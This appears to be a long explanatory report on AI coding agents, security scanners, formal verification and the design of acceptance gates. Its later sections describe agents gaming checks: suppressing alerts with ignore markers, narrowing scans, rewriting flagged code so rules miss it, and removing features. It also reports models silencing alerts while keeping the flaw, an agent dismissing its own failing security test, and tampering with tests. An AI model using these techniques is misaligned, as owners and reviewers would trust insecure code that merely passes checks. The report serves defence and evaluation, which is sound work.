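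- RiskyPy has 73 tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts, because its creators selected them that way. A language model judged whether each program worked and was secure.

The judge is the weakest part of the design. Two experienced engineers independently labelled 50 of the RiskyPy programs and agreed on only 33. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on about 85% of those 33, and matched each engineer's labels more often than the two engineers' labels matched each other. Its verdicts are probably as good as one engineer's opinion, which isn't a very firm standard.

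Before testing any guidance, Lunghi and colleagues checked how well alerts from Semgrep and Bandit identified insecure programs among those that worked. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

| Benchmark | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

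On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs from any of the three models, so a model that repaired every flagged weakness would still leave more than 94% of those programs insecure. On RiskyPy, the scanners caught nearly all the insecure programs by flagging almost every program, so an alert was barely any evidence that a program was insecure. On BaxBench, a flagged program was slightly less likely to be exploitable than an average one.

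RiskyPy is the most favourable setting for guidance, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did improve there:

| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Works without alerts | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1× |
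| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering raised the functional-and-secure rate by 11.9 percentage points, although fewer programs worked. But Self-Refine gained 11.0 points without a scanner, so the scanner mainly saved tokens. The experiment did not test a plain security reminder, which uses even fewer tokens. Steering's recommendations, which another language model wrote for each rule, may also have helped as much as the alerts did. Comment, which passes on only the scanner's message, did no better than no guidance.

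The gains didn't extend to the other models or benchmarks. No method significantly raised the functional-and-secure rate of either Qwen model on any benchmark, or of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on SecEvalPlus or BaxBench.

The results for individual rules suggest why. One rule calls for replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, a small change in one place. On two of the three models, steering solved more problems with this rule than it caused. Another rule flags `eval`, Python's version of the evaluator that makes the BaxBench calculator unsafe, and removing it usually means restructuring the surrounding code. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved this problem in 21 of 33 cases and never broke a working program, while Qwen2.5-72B solved it in 2 of 63 and broke the program in 23.

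### When an alert contradicts the task

The most frequent alert on BaxBench was wrong for every task. BaxBench runs each server in a container, a sealed-off environment, and requires it to listen on the address `0.0.0.0` so that it accepts connections from outside. Semgrep has a rule against that address because it can expose a program that should stay private. The usual fix is to accept connections only from the same machine, but that would make the server unreachable from outside the container.

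The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule interrupted an otherwise working program, the models removed the required setting anyway. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering reduced the share of BaxBench programs that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that attackers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but an attack can't succeed against an unreachable server. The share of programs that were both functional and secure fell by ten points.

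Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the code intact. Models sometimes keep flagged code too. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to fetch a web address that the user supplies, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept that behaviour in 53.4% of the cases where an alert flagged it. Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring a model to either fix the code or contest the alert by justifying the code from the specification. Until models do this reliably, the researchers recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them.

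Unlike the models in this study, a coding agent can run the program, so it might notice the damage. It could easily miss the damage in this case, though, because a test from the same machine as the server would get a normal reply, and the page would fail only after the owner put it online. Functional tests after a security repair therefore need to use the program the way its users will.

### Counting alerts and counting secure programs

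The study also shows that results depend on whether success is measured by the absence of alerts or by the independent judge. Lunghi and colleagues tested four methods (Steering, Comment and two versions of FDSP) against no guidance on three models, using RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to the judge, rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

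False alarms explain part of the difference, since removing a harmless line clears the alert without making the program safer. In other cases the alert disappeared but the program remained insecure, sometimes perhaps because of a second weakness that the scanner had not reported.

Kadam found the same pattern when comparing two methods that used equal numbers of model calls. Feeding alerts back to the model did better than choosing the best of several independent attempts, but only on alert counts. A language model judging code quality rated the feedback loop's code lower for every model tested. The loop also lowered scores on one set of functional tests by up to 9.94 points, although scores on newer contest problems did not clearly fall.

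The guidance experiment's results may not hold for current agents. The models were small or medium-sized and wrote single files without an agent's tools. Lunghi and colleagues used Semgrep's rules without tuning, and only 11 of the 225 rules ever interrupted the models. CodeQL would have been too slow to run after every line, but its more precise tracing might have produced fewer false alarms. An agent with a larger model and a better scanner could well do better.

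### What products check before delivery

Some users already get scans without asking for them. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), its coding agent has checked its own new code since October 2025. CodeQL searches the code for vulnerabilities, a second tool compares new packages with GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities, and a third looks for passwords and keys. Another Copilot feature reviews the code for quality. The agent tries to fix any problems they find before it finishes the pull request.

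The checks are free and on by default, and a project's administrators can switch off individual ones, for example if CodeQL takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to other companies' agents on its platform, including Claude and Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

This is close to a default requirement in practice, because it applies to people who have never heard of CodeQL and a project can waive it. If the shop kept its code on GitHub and used one of these agents there, the checks would probably catch the joined query. But GitHub says only that the agent "attempts to resolve" problems, and doesn't promise to hold back a pull request until every alert is gone. Somebody would have to add that condition to turn the checks into an acceptance gate. Given how often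 alerts are wrong, it would be better to block only on precise rules with simple fixes, such as the one against joined queries, and to require a written explanation for other alerts.

The evidence for the effect of these scans is thin. GitHub reports that they have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025, but without the number of pull requests or of vulnerabilities that got through, readers can't calculate precision or recall. The word "potential" also suggests that the figure counts alerts that agents resolved, many of which may have been false alarms.

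### Machine-checked proof

A scanner searches for known mistakes, while formal verification can show that a whole class of mistakes is absent. Someone first writes a precise specification of what the program must or must not do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a computer checks every step. This used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software.

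Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that changed this. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a processor runs. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, explains that the project automatically converted these tests into specifications. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test can only try some inputs.

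EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the program exits normally from each of 239 starting points, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer has the code check as it runs). The proofs fill about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports that, while writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. The proofs don't cover problems with several threads running at once, libraries that load while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

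A proof of this kind would be ideal for the heating controller whose function trusted the length in a sensor's message. It would establish that no message can make the function write past its 32 bytes. The manufacturer doesn't have to request that property, because no program should corrupt its own memory. Other properties come from a published document. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's official specification.

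Where no such document exists, the result is only as good as the specification that somebody writes. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier, and the word `ensures` introduces what must be true when a method finishes. The verifier would accept this method for finding the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
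  result := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, the method returns 0, which is wrong but satisfies the stated condition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated proofs have this kind of gap by reproducing an existing system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. On 164 short tasks with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` condition. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

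That system's instructions didn't require such conditions, and a useful condition needn't refer to a separate specification, so the 1.9% understates how many proofs were meaningful. The researchers' own system required the link for every program, yet 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. This is most likely because the specification didn't capture what the task required, although errors in the tests or tools could also contribute.

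Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw the same conclusion from practice at a company that sells formal verification. They argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. Those assumptions can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the proof language, on which the program depended. Proofs can still catch bugs that a reviewing model overlooks. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how formal verification found bugs in the code of the Monad blockchain that frontier models had missed in the company's trials.

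For the shop's invoice page, the specification could be one line:

```text
for every user u and invoice i:  if the page shows i to u, then u owns i
```

A model could write this line, prove that the page satisfies it and have a computer check the proof. The proof would then guarantee that the bookkeeper is locked out of every invoice, unless somebody had asked the owner first.

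## Passing the scanner without removing the weakness

A clean scan can be misleading, because a change can make an alert disappear without removing the weakness behind it.

Suppose a scanner flags the query built by joining strings on the invoice page, an agent receives the alert with an instruction to fix it, and the next scan is clean. The agent may have parameterized the query or changed something that affects only the scan, and the owner can't tell which from the scan result.

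### Gaming and what resembles it

An agent games a check when it works toward passing the check and leaves unmet the requirement that the check stands for. Other outcomes can look much the same from outside:

| Outcome | On the invoice page | What the agent was trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The agent keeps the joined query but stops the scanner from reporting it | Get a clean scan |
| Blind spot | The scanner has no rule for the missing ownership check and never raises an alert | Build the page |
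| Failed repair | The agent checks only that the number starts with a digit, which clears the alert but doesn't stop the attack | Remove the weakness |
| Overcompliance | The agent obeys a false alarm about the server's address, and customers can't reach the page | Follow the alert |

Overcompliance is almost the opposite of gaming, since the agent takes the alert more seriously than the task.

Lunghi and colleagues used the label "Silenced" for cases in which an alert disappeared and the program still worked but remained insecure. This happened in 28 of 354 cases (7.9%) with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and in 8.5% and 6.2% with the two Qwen models. The label also covers failed repairs, and programs in which the model fixed the flagged weakness but left a different one, so it doesn't mean that a model hid anything.

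### Evidence of what the agent was aiming at

The final code rarely shows why it passed the scanner. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba makes a similar distinction for functional tests. A wrong solution may pass because the tests cover too little, or because the agent exploited a shortcut, such as finding the original fix online. The team distinguishes these cases by examining the full record of commands, opened files and edits. Trying a shortcut doesn't guarantee a pass. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

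The clearest evidence that an agent knowingly left a weakness in place would be that it correctly described the injection vulnerability in its notes, then made an edit that only cleared the scanner alert. Editing and rescanning until the alert disappears would be weaker evidence, because human developers do that too, often believing they have fixed the problem.

Researchers could also run the same task with and without the alert, to see whether edits that preserve the weakness appear only when the agent knows about the scanner. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, made this comparison on 172 real vulnerabilities that CodeQL had detected. When the model saw the alerts, it wrote ordinary-looking changes that silenced 26.2% of them. When asked only to tidy up the code, it silenced none. But Cao, Ding and Xu had told the model to keep the flaw in the first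 case, so the experiment shows that a model can do this, not that agents do it on their own.

An observer could easily mistake some of the failures in LSCBench for gaming. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks that no other code called. The agent had no scanner to satisfy and couldn't see the hidden tests, so it more likely left the work unfinished than added the checks to impress a reviewer. When Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes decided that the test was too strict and left the problem in place. Wu and colleagues know this only because they read the record of its work. Dismissing a problem it had noticed is a serious failure, but it isn't gaming.

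### Four routes to a clean scan

The simplest route is to mark the alert as ignored. Most scanners accept a comment for this purpose, because false alarms are common. With an invented marker, the invoice query could look like this:

```python
# scanner-ignore: invoice numbers contain only digits
row = db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
).fetchone()
```

The scan is now clean, but the reason given for the marker is false, because a visitor can type anything into the web address. A simple rule also flags a query that joins two fixed pieces of text, and the same marker would be justified there.

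Suppressing an alert is not in itself gaming the scanner. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies each warning as real or false, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the false ones. Its instructions favour a suppression marker that covers a single line over one that covers a whole class, because the wider marker could also hide warnings about code added later.

An agent can also narrow the scan, for example by excluding a folder or switching off a rule. This too has legitimate uses, such as leaving out files that another program generates. It is harder to notice than a marker because the flagged code doesn't change.

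An agent can also rewrite the code to do the same thing in a form the scanner's rule doesn't cover. The change may look like routine tidying, and it can happen by accident when somebody keeps editing until the scan is clean. As Cao and colleagues point out, GitHub evaluates its assistant for fixing alerts by checking that the alert is gone, no new one has appeared and the project's tests still pass. These checks don't test whether the attack still works.

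Finally, the agent can remove the feature that triggered the alert. For example, an invoice page that returns "not found" for every request has no SQL injection vulnerability. The owner would soon notice that the page was broken, but an evaluation based only on alerts would count it as secure.

### Broken programs that count as secure

That kind of evaluation has made some methods for generating secure code look much better than they are. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) re-evaluated SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on Python tasks. It checked each program with the scanners CodeQL and Bandit, with GPT-4o as a judge, and with unit tests for both functionality and security. The percentages are shares of all the programs each method should have produced.

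| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Passes the unit tests | Doesn't work | Passes all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 7.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 10.2% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 15.5% |

The headline finding, that scanners overstated security by 7 to 21 times, comes from dividing CodeQL's figure by the unit-test figure. The ratio is about 7.4 for PromSec (98.5 / 13.3) and 21.6 for SafeCoder (64.8 / 3.0). Tessa and colleagues also compare a scanner's result with the result of all four checks combined. SVEN falls from 66.3% to 7.0%, and SafeCoder from 54.6% to 10.2%. The 54.6% is Bandit's figure, although the paper's text attributes it to CodeQL.

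Some of these numbers must be wrong, because the last column is higher than the unit-test column in every row, even though a program that passes all four checks must pass the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the last column nearly matches the share that GPT-4o alone considered secure (7.0% and 10.1%), so the researchers may have combined the checks incorrectly. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but on either figure fewer than one program in six was both secure and working.

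The paper's summary also describes the 37% to 60% as the share of "secure" outputs that don't work, but the table gives these figures as shares of all expected outputs. The table still shows that many broken programs counted as secure. CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs, so at least 58.5% must have been broken and free of CodeQL alerts. The same subtraction gives at least 32.9% for SVEN and 28.3% for SafeCoder.

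In one example, PromSec had to write a function that reads form data from a web request. Its version treated the request as the wrong kind of object and crashed, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. The unit tests can also fail sound code, as they did when PromSec wrote a program for creating an encryption key but didn't put the code inside the function that the task had named. A few failures like this would make the scanners look less accurate than they are.

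Tessa and colleagues write that the methods "have learned to game evaluation metrics", but their evidence doesn't support the claim that the methods aim to do so. SVEN's training loss doesn't involve a scanner. PromSec revises a program until the scanner Bandit finds no weakness, but as Lunghi and colleagues note, the language model inside PromSec never receives Bandit's report. This procedure can favour broken programs without any model trying to deceive a scanner. The flaw is in the measurement, because a program that crashes early has few opportunities to do anything dangerous.

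The models, CodeLlama-7B for SafeCoder and GPT-3.5 Turbo for PromSec, are also old and small by current standards, so the low success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The mismatch between measures has persisted since those models, as shown by the experiment in which alert counts improved significantly in 12 comparisons but independently judged security did so in only 2.

### Security tests that a comment can pass

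Replacing a scanner with tests doesn't help if the tests also search the text of the code. The public cases in LSCBench came with security tests from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. Experts working with Wu and colleagues examined these tests and found that many checked for a keyword or an error message in the source file, and that some never loaded the program. An agent could pass such a test by putting the right words in a comment. Adding a single comment line was enough to make one set of tests pass.

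The experts had all the tests rewritten to attack the running program. To check the new tests, the researchers built a control that they call a narrated candidate. It is the vulnerable program with every line of the official fix pasted in as a comment. For the invoice query, it would look like this:

```python
#     "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,)
row = db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
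).fetchone()
```

The program behaves as before, so a sound security test must fail it, but a test that searches the file for `number = ?` would pass it. The researchers dropped any task whose tests accepted the narrated candidate. They also required the security tests to fail on the vulnerable program and pass on the repaired one, and the functional tests to pass on both. Of the 226 public cases, 215 met this requirement.

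Other benchmarks have similar problems. Wu and colleagues found that a file-deletion test in SALLM, an older benchmark, checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists. A Django test in SusVibes checks that the code calls a particular helper function, so it could reject a different but equally safe solution.

### Real pull requests

There is very little field data on how coding agents game scanners. No published study appears to have counted how often agents suppress security or lint alerts (lint tools check style and common mistakes) in real pull requests, or how many of those suppressions were wrong.

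*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 that agents had submitted on GitHub. The agents mostly did supporting work such as tests, documentation, configuration and better error handling. The study examines how often people accepted these changes and how long review took, but doesn't count suppressions.

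Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, in *Trust but Verify?*, used language models to look for risky patterns in configuration files, scripts and similar places in 4,022 agent pull requests, and flagged 38.9% of the requests. Most of the patterns were loosely specified versions of packages and tools, which are unrelated to silencing a scanner. The study is more informative about review. It found 74 genuine passwords or keys, about two thirds of them introduced by people. Reviewers and security bots raised no warning about 60 of the 74.

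Studies of agents that cheat on functional tests can't fill this gap. In those tasks, a complete solution often exists online, and training rewards the agent for passing. An agent that receives a scanner alert during ordinary work has different incentives and tools. The pull requests that Siddiq and colleagues used would be a good starting point for counting hidden alerts directly. Researchers could search the added lines for ignore markers and changed scanner settings, have specialists judge whether each hidden alert was real, and compare the results with people's changes in the same projects. Without the specialists' judgement, an agent that correctly dismissed false alarms would be counted as cheating.

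### Designing the acceptance gate

A gate can block most of these routes without knowing what the agent intended. The most useful addition is to run functional and security tests together. The invoice project already has a test in which customer 17 requests a stranger's invoice and must get "not found". A page that always answers "not found" would pass it, so the gate needs two more:

```python
def test_own_invoice_opens():
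    log_in(customer=17)
    page = client.get("/invoice?number=1042")  # belongs to customer 17
    assert page.status_code == 200

def test_quote_trick_finds_nothing():
    log_in(customer=17)
    page = client.get("/invoice", query_string={"number": "' OR 'a'='a"})
    assert page.status_code == 404
```

The first test catches an agent that removes the function, much as SecCoderX's length score discourages empty programs in training. The second fails as long as this trick can exploit the joined query, whatever the comments or scanner settings. LSCBench requires both kinds of test to reach the program by the same route, so an agent that blocks the attack by disabling that route also loses its functional score. Tests that can't run count as failures, since a few of the unfinished projects the researchers submitted as a control passed every security test, mostly because the server couldn't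 start and there was nothing to attack.

Tests still cover only the attacks somebody thought of, which is a reason to add a check independent of the scanner guiding the agent. A second scanner may not be independent enough. Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, and that alerts from the two tools rose and fell together. Of the rewrites that stopped CodeQL's alerts in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, 30 could be tested with two other tools, and 16 of those escaped these tools as well.

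A language model can judge changes that no rule covers, but its judgment is not conclusive either. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), models that reviewed repairs for signs of reduced security did better than static tools overall, but on the harder of two test sets they were right only 55.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. When an attack is available to run against the program, its result is stronger evidence.

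The gate should also treat every new suppression as a change that needs approval. It should compile the list from the changed lines and not from the agent's summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in only 1.7% of cases, but some of those descriptions claimed changes that didn't exist. For the ignored invoice alert, the entry might read:

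```text
Hidden alert:    SQL command built from joined text (invoice page)
Agent's reason:  invoice numbers contain only digits
Attack test:     FAILED, a quote in the number opened an invoice
Decision:        waiting for a person
```

The shop's owner can't assess the rule but can understand the third line. For some rules, the gate doesn't need to prompt anyone. It could refuse every suppression of the rule against building queries by joining strings and have the agent rewrite the query, even if the alert was a false alarm. Suppression is still right when the task requires what the rule forbids, as with the server address in BaxBench.

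Approval of a suppression works only if a person gives it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where agents used employees' accounts, which makes a recorded approval weaker evidence that a person made the decision. An agent should therefore have its own account, without the right to approve suppressions. The gate must also block the merge until a person has decided. According to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), 79% of agents' pull requests in one collection and 49% in another were merged without any outside comment or review. The person who started the agent may have read some of them, but there is no record of it.

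Finally, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the settings of the scan that checks its work. LSCBench uses a separate container to rebuild the program with a fixed script and run the tests, and it copies in only the files that the agent was allowed to write. A project can do the same with its scanner, keeping the rules and the list of folders where the agent can propose changes but not make them. The final scan can run with ignore markers disabled and compare the alerts with a list of approved exceptions.

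The gate's report also has to list whatever the scan left out. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source AI security scanners and found that some hide suppressed findings without even giving a count. Evron considers an omission disclosed only if the tool's report names the missing item or gives a count that a reader can trace to it.

The tests need the same protection as the scanner settings, because an agent that can edit the ownership test can make it pass without fixing the code. The tests will sometimes need to change, such as when the shop hires a bookkeeper. The agent can then draft a new test, and the owner can confirm who may open which invoices before the gate starts using it.
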